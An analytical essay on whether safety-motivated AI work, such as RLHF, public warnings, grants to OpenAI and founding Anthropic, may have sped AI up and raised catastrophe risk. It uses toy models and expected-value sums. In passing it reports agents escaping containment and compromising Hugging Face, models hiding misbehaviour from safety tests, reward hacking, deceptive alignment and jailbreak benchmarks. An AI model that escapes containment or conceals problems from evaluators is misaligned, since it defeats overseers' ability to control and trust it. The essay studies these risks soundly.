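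The simple formula leaves out the possibility that, without the early research, developers would have proceeded "in a different way". Christiano thought that this research had pushed people away from improvised fixes and towards a cleaner method that lets developers change what they reward. The research can also speed up safety work and the product by different amounts. His team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and he believed that companies would have developed it once it did. In that case, the research might have started follow-up safety work two years early but brought the product forward by only three months. With b at 2 and h at 3, the net effect would be 24 × 2 − 3 × 3 = +39, even though a month of the product does more harm than a month of the safety work does good.

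The defence therefore depends on the early years having been useful for safety, and Christiano himself weakened that claim. He thought the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only later. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results on a much smaller model, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. He admitted that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. If only 2 of the 24 early months were useful, the sum becomes 2 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −5.

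Christiano thought the stronger criticism of safety researchers was that they had helped train large language models at all, but that work may not be separable from RLHF. Amodei has since recalled that OpenAI scaled up its models because the early ones were not clever enough for RLHF to work on. If that was an important reason, RLHF began accelerating AI well before ChatGPT, and neither Habryka's estimate nor Christiano's includes that earlier acceleration.

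## Whether faster AI progress makes catastrophe more or less likely

Knowing how many weeks RLHF saved would not settle whether it did harm. That also depends on how much each week changes the probability of catastrophe, and in which direction. Call this rate h: the change in the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points, for each week by which very powerful AI arrives sooner. (The h in the earlier sums stood more loosely for units of harm per month.)

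Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and thinks another year of preparation would lower it to 15%. Their h averages 5/52, or about 0.1 percentage points per week, which is positive, so by their estimates faster progress is harmful. h would be zero if all the danger came from the step to powerful AI and nobody would use the extra time to make that step safer. It would be negative if moving faster now brought something more useful than the lost week, such as an earlier warning or slower progress just before powerful AI.

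The benefits of powerful AI are not part of h. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Cures like that are a serious reason to want AI sooner, but they don't make catastrophe less likely.

There is also no reason to expect h to be the same every year. A week in 2018, when hardly anyone was working on the dangers of advanced AI, may have been worth much less than a week now.

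### Less time at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that speed is dangerous, and that a country such as the United States should not prioritize it in order to build AGI before its rivals. Part of their argument uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, the capability frontier is the highest level of AI capability a developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the highest level it can build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as the range is above the frontier. AI research in general raises the frontier, while safety research raises the range.

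In an invented example, the range starts 6 points above the frontier, and the frontier rises by 10 points a year while the range rises by 8. They meet after three years, when the frontier has risen by 30 points. If AI research doubles in speed and safety research does not, the gap closes by 12 points a year, and they meet after six months, when the frontier has risen by only 10 points. If both double in speed, they meet after eighteen months, when the frontier has again risen by 30 points. So in this model, faster AI research brings danger at a lower level of ability only if safety research speeds up by a smaller factor.

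Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect safety research to fall behind. If AI development runs twice as fast, a better system replaces each one in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study each system and use it in their work. They have therefore made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of ability. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety.

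A common reply is that alignment research needs advanced systems, so slowing AI would slow alignment too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two good reasons for this: results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems may be able to do alignment research themselves. But even if what a researcher learns in a month depends only on how capable the available systems are, doubling the pace of AI progress halves the number of months at each level of capability. The reply is therefore a reason to spend less time on weak systems, but not to spend less time on strong ones.

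For faster AI progress to be harmless, whatever speeds up AI research would also have to speed up safety research just as much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, including Greaves, 2026) says that using AI systems to do AI research could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, because it matters which technologies arrive first. If AI forecasting of attacks improves faster than AI help with building weapons, defenders will be better prepared at each level of danger. But safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if a system hides its misbehaviour.

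Racing also makes existing safety research less useful. Much of that research is risk evaluation: testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting progress and auditing models for hidden goals. In the toy model, a developer uses it to learn that the frontier is about to cross the range. This warning is of little use if the developer cannot stop because a rival would overtake it. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop, slow down or steer "capability restraint".

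Some dangers would remain even if alignment research succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Only one is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting it, a cascade of disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual, voluntary handover of power to machines. Dealing with these requires laws, treaties and changes of habit, which all take time. Public debate also needs some openness, which racing discourages. But legislators find it hard to prepare for systems nobody has seen, so some of the time gained early is of little use to them too.

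A race is a much bigger change than a week's acceleration, but the acceleration can lead to a race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs, two countries get 3 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The case for restraint depends on each country being able to influence the other's decision, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue is possible. A product that convinces rivals they are in a race could do more harm than its direct effect on timelines would suggest. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that he was most concerned about ChatGPT bringing in more competitors, and that Google and Microsoft seemed to him much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

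### Overhang and the ten-billion-dollar training run

Christiano's defence of RLHF relied partly on overhang, the potential for rapid progress that builds up during a delay. He argued that if chatbots stay clumsy, people underestimate the models behind them, so progress is slower at first and more abrupt once people notice their mistake. He also argued that if companies spend less on training now, they have more room to increase spending later. He thought it significantly better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

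The price of a training run might matter because a lower price when AI becomes dangerous leaves more room for a sudden leap and lets more groups afford to take part. Suppose the most that anyone could quickly raise for a single run is $100 billion. A developer already spending $10 billion per run could increase its spending tenfold, while one spending $1 billion could increase it a hundredfold.

Christiano expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. That would make h small but not negative. A negative h would require a further benefit, and he suggested one in a later footnote, where he called waking the public up a week earlier "plausibly positive". Even if it wasn't, he thought the harm was minor, because so little work to reduce AI risk was being done in a typical week of 2018.

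It is hard to judge, even in hindsight, whether early attention helps. One commenter expected a sudden wave of impressive products to alarm ordinary people and increase support for regulation, and thought big companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Habryka expected regulation to be much harder with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. By September 2026, there was evidence for both views. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. The same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

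### Which weeks disappear

Research can only speed up what comes after it, so the time it saves must come from a particular stage of AI development. Suppose developers will have weak AI systems for the next 72 months, nearly dangerous systems for the following 48 months, and dangerous ones from month 120. Suppose also that a month of safety research produces 1 unit of progress with weak systems and 5 with nearly dangerous ones.

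| Path | Months with weak systems | Months with nearly dangerous systems | Dangerous systems arrive | Safety progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 72 | 48 | month 120 | 312 |
| Everything later shifts forward by six months | 66 | 48 | month 114 | 306 |
| The last stretch shrinks by six months | 72 | 42 | month 114 | 282 |
| Early progress is faster, but the end date stays the same | 66 | 54 | month 120 | 336 |

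The second and third paths bring dangerous systems equally close, but one loses 6 units of safety progress and the other loses 30. In the fourth path, early progress uses up the overhang, so the final approach is slower and safety progress gains 24 units. If a month of research were equally productive at every stage, the second and third paths would each lose 6 units and the fourth would gain nothing.

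Real cases probably fall between the second path and the fourth. Let s be the share of each week saved early that gets added to the last stretch. Each week saved early then removes 1 unit of safety research and adds 5s units, so safety research gains overall if s is above one fifth. If overhang canceled most of the benefit of a delay, s would be above one half, and faster early progress would help safety research on these numbers. Legislators and other institutions that need calendar time would still lose the remaining 1 − s of each week.

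In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) apply the same test to deliberate slowdowns. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but that this makes the slowdown harmful only if faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They also note that some limits might last, or that developers might lift them gradually, either of which would avoid releasing the overhang all at once.

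Someone can therefore consistently believe that h was close to zero, or even negative, for research done in 2018 and is clearly positive for research done today. In the example, losing a week from the last stretch is five times as bad as losing one earlier, and there is no later stretch in which to make it up. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed fivefold advantage.

### Evidence from 2026 on late safety work

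Christiano gave a reason for expecting such an advantage. He thought the great majority of effective safety work would come once people had systems much closer to posing a risk, because only those would show interesting forms of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how they are scored) and deceptive alignment (behaving well only until they can safely stop). In 2026 researchers could begin to check this, and whether the systems could do some of the safety work themselves.

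An incident in the summer of 2026 fits what he expected. Axios reported that OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers could imagine such an escape in 2018, but they had no real case to study because no language model of the time could have carried one out.

There are also some signs that AI can do research. Lehane wrote that AI agents could perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Nobody could have bought research labour like that in 2018. But capabilities teams can use AI agents too, and Chan and colleagues found it unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They recommended that companies start tracking the difference.

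Safety research may gain less from AI help in choosing what to work on. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Benchmarks soon show which idea was better, but a good result on a safety test is harder to interpret because the model may only have learned to hide the problem. Skill at predicting benchmark results therefore might not carry over to safety research.

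Suppose AI did all the late safety research in the example above but achieved three eighths less than the example assumes. The advantage of late work would drop from 5 to about 3.1, and s would have to exceed 32% instead of 20% for early speed to help. A loss of that size would be bearable if people knew about it, but a hidden loss would be worse because a researcher who trusts a badly run experiment may abandon a good idea.

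Fortune (2026) reported that some people working on AI expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, to produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment would not keep pace. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

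Late systems are therefore plausibly much better subjects for safety research, but it is unclear whether they are good safety researchers. Their usefulness as subjects is enough to make time in the final stage of AI development valuable. The uncertainty about their research ability is a reason to want more of that time, since people have to check their work.

### The developers ask for limits

In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began to say publicly that progress was too fast. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up, which is close to a verbal statement of Carlsmith's model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported. Lehane added that OpenAI should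 put certain safety standards first if it could not meet them without slowing capability growth. OpenAI also wanted to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, which requires enough time with each generation.

In November Pachocki proposed measuring the pace of AI progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that he published OpenAI's own record, although it gave competitors a clearer picture of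 the company's position, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

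Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two of these drawbacks. Laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. The first is a real gap in the proposal, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss before reinforcement learning but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

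Kaplan's second worry is also about overhang, but of unused algorithms rather than the unspent money that worried Christiano. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is a serious drawback. Someone could leak or steal the unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without it. They would prefer to limit research on better training methods as well. They add that a developer could cheat with a model that never predicts the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity, and so passes any limit, but could still be extremely capable. Even so, they think the proposal would do more good than harm as it stands.

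These statements are some evidence that h is now positive, because the people making them know the systems well and earn a great deal from speed. OpenAI had also already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". But a shared limit would also hold back a company's rivals, so a company gives up less by asking for one than by slowing down alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The developers are also talking about the last stretch of AI development, where the argument from lost time is strongest, so their alarm in 2026 is compatible with Christiano's view that losing a week did little harm in 2018.

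## Other ways safety-motivated work can raise risk

If RLHF research did harm, it did so by making a product better. People worried about AI have also publicised its dangers, funded AI companies, founded an AI company, and published increasingly precise methods for controlling models. Where the possible harm comes from speeding up AI, the sign of the effect depends on h. But some of this work could do harm even if speed made no difference, by helping people misuse AI or by making developers feel safer than they are.

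### Warnings that attract builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about the dangers of superhuman AI in the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Both wanted people to work on safety long before anyone could build such a system. But warning that a machine might take over the world also means arguing that the machine is possible and would be extremely powerful. An ambitious reader could accept the argument and conclude that the right people should build it first.

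The evidence that this happened is mostly testimony. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the idea of AGI was far from respectable, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Other evidence is consistent with this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In early 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By the end of that year he had helped found OpenAI with Elon Musk, who was saying similar things.

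The pattern recurred inside OpenAI. The company had warned in 2019 that its model GPT-2 could be dangerous, and larger models might be worse. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible and delay the release, to give it a longer lead over less careful rivals.

It is much harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Cheap graphics chips and the transformer made large language models possible, and the people who developed them had other motives. But Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put unqualified sums into scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it was worthwhile. If she is right, and if OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, the warnings may have brought the boom forward by years. Defenders can reply that many of the first safety researchers entered the field because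 of the same warnings, and that without them somebody would eventually have tried to build AGI with no such researchers around.

### A grant that came with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation that funds AI safety research, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The grant was for general support, but the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

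The foundation reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Plans made more than ten years ahead rarely survive, so it preferred a close relationship with an organisation like OpenAI to any single line of research. After three years, it intended to ask whether OpenAI seemed to be helping to reduce risk, or was at least starting to with the foundation's help. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

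The grant could do harm through the money or through the credibility it gave OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if even that sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, namely public support for its claim to be a safety project.

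Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is behind Open Philanthropy, sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down, as he hopes it did.

Another participant in the same discussion replied that research funding pays for more attempts, which makes a success more likely. Suppose an ambitious experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to win over a big investor. Thirty experiments then have a 26% chance of at least one success. But if a laboratory can already afford 300, thirty more raise its chance by only about one percentage point. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, though it is unclear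 how much they would have paid.

The benefits are even harder to estimate. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner joined it later that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. One forum commenter remembers a member of the foundation's staff saying that the partnership had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing them. That may well be true, but outsiders can't weigh those changes against the possible harm.

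### A safety company that competes

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. They also hoped that a careful company at the front of the field would push others to match its standards, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". The obvious danger is that the company becomes another competitor in the race to build more capable models, because training them is very expensive and staying at the front requires attracting investors and selling products.

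A 2025 essay posted on two forums popular with safety researchers makes the case against Anthropic's founders, whom its author calls "moderate accelerationists". While still at OpenAI, they helped make its language models about a thousand times larger in three years and published the scaling laws that rivals could use to do the same. Anthropic then gave the impression that it would not push the frontier forward, but by April 2023 it was pitching a much more powerful model to investors. The author guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thinks Anthropic's future founders removed most of the obstacles to it.

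The author acknowledges that the essay is not a balanced analysis. Anthropic's staff had already made the case for their work, and he wanted to make a clear case against it. He therefore leaves out most of the founders' technical safety research, to which he gives little or no weight. If the benefits count for nothing, any harm makes the total negative, so the essay is better evidence that the harm was large than that it outweighed the benefit.

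It also combines two decisions with different effects. Anthropic released its first chatbot in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off the boom, so founding the company cannot have started the boom, though the founders' earlier work on GPT-3 may have. The harm from founding Anthropic would have come later, if OpenAI and Google moved faster because they had another strong rival.

One reader replied that if everyone worried about AI refused to work on the most advanced systems, the main effect would be to leave that work to people who aren't worried, and the delay would be small by comparison. This is a good argument for careful people joining AI companies, but a weaker one for founding a new company, because the departure of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with fewer careful people.

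Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, also responded to the essay. He said that critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He argued that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This is a hedge because his investments do best when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work most needs his money.

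Tallinn granted that the criticism is fair if he should choose as though he were deciding for everyone who reasons like him. One investor's refusal changes little, but refusal by all safety-minded investors might have changed more. Wei Dai gave simpler reasons for turning down a chance to invest. He didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or acquire a financial interest in thinking well of them. Tallinn still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. "Sign uncertainty sucks," he wrote, adding that the subject keeps coming up when the fund he supports debates its grants.

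### Research that also makes models more capable

To prevent such side effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general ability, and that more cautious researchers should avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They argue that research should make AI safer than it would have become by default. For example, to make models more truthful, they recommend working on calibration (matching a model's confidence to how often it is right) and honesty rather than accuracy, because making a model more accurate makes it more capable in general.

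Some researchers have applied the rule to themselves. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a way to steer a model by changing its internal activity, includes a questionnaire about the paper's balance between safety and capabilities. One answer is that the method only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve its abilities. This is reasonable, but the researchers are assessing their own method.

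Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to replace such judgments with a measurement. (Hendrycks and Mazeika were among them.) They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They computed the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
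3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
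|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation suits human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
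| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked general ability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It was hard to tell by intuition which benchmarks had this problem. Even two measures of calibration differed. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score can be split into a calibration error and a second term that is small when a model is highly accurate, so a highly accurate model scores well even if it isn't especially well calibrated.

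These correlations are easy to mistake for capabilities externalities. A high correlation means that more capable models get better scores, but a researcher who raises the score has not necessarily made models more capable. Measuring a technique's externality would require testing the same model's general ability with and without it. A high correlation does suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve, in which case research on it has a smaller counterfactual effect on safety. Ren and colleagues make this point and advise researchers to work on problems that will persist in larger models.

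Newer measurements also show that ability and safety are often only weakly related. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but scored much better on safety.

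*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models' general knowledge scores had a correlation of +0.60 with success at practical retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding newer models, for a total of about 40, moved the two safety correlations to −0.16 and +0.34, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there may be no real change in either.

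Results depend heavily on the choice of models and scoring rule. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. The correlation between general knowledge and recognising the harmless records was 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, and 0.16 among twenty. The benchmark's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 out of 1, more than five of the 21 real models.

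This makes the rule hard to use as a funding test. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold, though it accepts that nobody can cleanly separate capability from alignment. Whether a project passes might depend on which models are used to measure the correlation. A project might also pass while speeding up AI considerably, since the correlation does not measure that effect.

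Effective safety methods also tend to make models more useful, and companies adopt them partly for that reason. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Method A would cut it to 18% if every developer used it, but it makes products worse, so only 10% do. Method B would cut it only to 19%, but customers like the results, so 90% of developers use it. If the benefit is proportional to use, A lowers the probability by 0.2 percentage points and B by 0.9. If h, the risk added by each week of acceleration, is 0.1 points, B is the better choice unless it brings powerful AI forward by more than seven weeks.

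A ban on capabilities externalities would exclude B, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's milder rule about the balance between safety and capabilities might allow it. Applying the milder rule requires estimates of both effects, which are missing. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey about research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that studying how new abilities emerge as models grow could help developers produce dangerous abilities as well as warn people about them.

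### Control for whoever holds the controls

Alignment research could also do harm if it succeeds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A badly misaligned AGI is dangerous, but a would-be dictator cannot rely on it to carry out a long plan. Alignment would make the AGI obedient, so if it were also powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever it obeyed could use it to do so.

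Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the risks of misalignment and misuse must trade off. A system that served everyone's interests would leave nobody outside the group it was meant to benefit. A system might also be aligned enough not to seize power, yet not adapt to every change in its owner's plans. They call alignment static if the system's goals match its owner's now, and dynamic if the match continues as the owner's goals change. Static alignment makes misuse harder, but it can turn into misalignment when the owner changes their mind.

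In practice, though, the leading techniques are general tools. A developer can use human feedback to reward almost any behaviour, and can cheaply retrain a safe model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers wrote that constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Even corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, can be misused, because a thief or a corrupt official can issue corrections too. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps prevent misuse, but users keep finding ways round it.

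Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that the argument is speculative, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet, and that it covers only a few techniques. They still want alignment research to continue, because a powerful system with goals of its own would be extremely dangerous whether or not anyone could misuse it. They recommend putting more effort into measures that should lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse, such as outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, less intense competition and models that are robust against manipulation.

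Safety techniques are already being misused for censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Censors can remove material from the training data, reward the model for approved answers, or add hidden instructions and filters once it is in use. Filtering the data changes the model most deeply but takes a lot of resources, while hidden instructions take few and work immediately.

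China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also control what a model says. After Musk publicly objected to some answers from his company's chatbot, Grok, the company changed its hidden instructions to suit his views, and some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

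These cases show that censors use alignment methods, but not how much censorship the research has added. China controlled its internet for decades before chatbots existed, and as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a government can ban a model it dislikes. People may learn more from a censored chatbot than from having none. But a model trained to avoid a subject can recognise it in wordings that a list of forbidden words would miss, and can give a slanted answer without the user noticing.

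Ball and Hackemann consider the view that alignment research should stop, and that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like software that bypasses internet blocks. They reject it because poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and the danger grows as AI systems act more independently. They prefer independent audits, tests for censorship and a choice of competing models, though the last of these is in tension with the case against racing.

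### Feeling safer than one is

Risk compensation happens when people take more risks because something has made them safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. He thought the rules saved people inside cars but also led drivers to take more chances, which killed more pedestrians.

Later studies have mostly found weaker effects. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that people drove more dangerously when wearing them. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found that most did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists reckless. But people do sometimes compensate. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers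 took corners more sharply.

The traffic researcher James Hedlund suggested in 2000 that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects what they do, when they have something to gain from extra risk and when nobody controls their behaviour. All four conditions seem likely to hold for an AI company. It knows about its own safeguards, decides what to release partly based on them, earns more by releasing sooner and faces few outside checks. This makes it plausible that AI developers compensate, but no studies like those on seat belts show that they do, or by how much.

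Suppose a new monitoring tool halves the chance of a serious accident each time a company gives an AI agent a sensitive task. If the company responds by handing over 50% more such tasks, accidents still fall by a quarter. If it hands over three times as many, they rise by half. Tripling the tasks may still be sensible if the extra work is valuable enough and the harm from accidents falls on the company, but much of it would fall on other people. If the tool does nothing but the company believes it works, tripling the number of tasks triples the accidents.

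Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in a footnote that alignment techniques that work, but not reliably enough, might give a false impression of safety and lead people to be less careful. They set this possibility aside because it raises different questions from the rest of their argument. Misleading benchmarks could create this false impression. Ren and colleagues complain that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported results as safety gains on a test that largely measures general ability. They add that work by well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety work by default, and that scientists have a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety research when they apply for grants.

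Defenders of safety research can reply that much of it makes people less confident. Researchers who break a safeguard or expose a bad benchmark give developers a reason to be careful, and if companies didn't have imperfect safeguards, they might well release the same systems with none. But some plans for governing AI depend on compensation by design. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would loosen as safety methods improved, so if developers overrated a safeguard, they would be allowed to build a more powerful system than they could control.

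## Why the expected value may have no sign

The same piece of safety work can prevent harm directly and cause harm by speeding up AI, so a verdict on it has to combine the two. In the simplest case, which leaves out misuse and false reassurance, the sum is

change in the probability of catastrophe = h × t − b

Here t is the number of weeks by which the work brings powerful AI forward, h is the change in the probability of catastrophe for each of those weeks, and b is the direct safety benefit. Both h and b are in percentage points. (In an earlier sum, b stood for units of good per month.) The ranges below are illustrative and loosely follow the 2023 guesses about acceleration and the arguments over whether faster progress is dangerous, but nobody has measured any of these quantities.

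| Input | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, weeks of acceleration | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| h, points per week | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| b, points of direct benefit | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |

A positive result means the work makes catastrophe more likely. The worst combination gives 0.05 × 4 − 0.01 = +0.19 points, and the best gives −0.01 × 4 − 0.10 = −0.14. If the work changes nothing else about the future, its expected value has the opposite sign to the result.

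Someone with a single probability distribution can calculate an expected change as well as a range. If h and t are independent, the average of h × t is the average of h times the average of t. With all three averages at their midpoints, the expected change is 0.02 × 2.25 − 0.055 = −0.01, a slight benefit. If the average of h is 0.03 instead, the expected change is about +0.01, a slight harm. The work breaks even when h = b / t, which is about 0.024 points per week at the midpoints. The sign of the expected change therefore depends on whether a lost week adds more or less than about one chance in 4,000 of catastrophe.

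The assumption that h and t are independent is also a guess. If companies are racing hard, a popular product might both bring powerful AI forward by more weeks and make each lost week more dangerous. If h and t are each equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges, a correlation of about 0.57 between them is enough to cancel the slight benefit. We often have evidence about two things separately but little about how they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general bounds on how likely two events are to happen together. If each has a 60% probability, the probability of both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

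### When evidence does not fix a probability

The evidence may not be enough to work out the right averages. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You could name a probability that the next object will be toothpaste, but it is hard to see what would make that number better than one slightly higher or lower.

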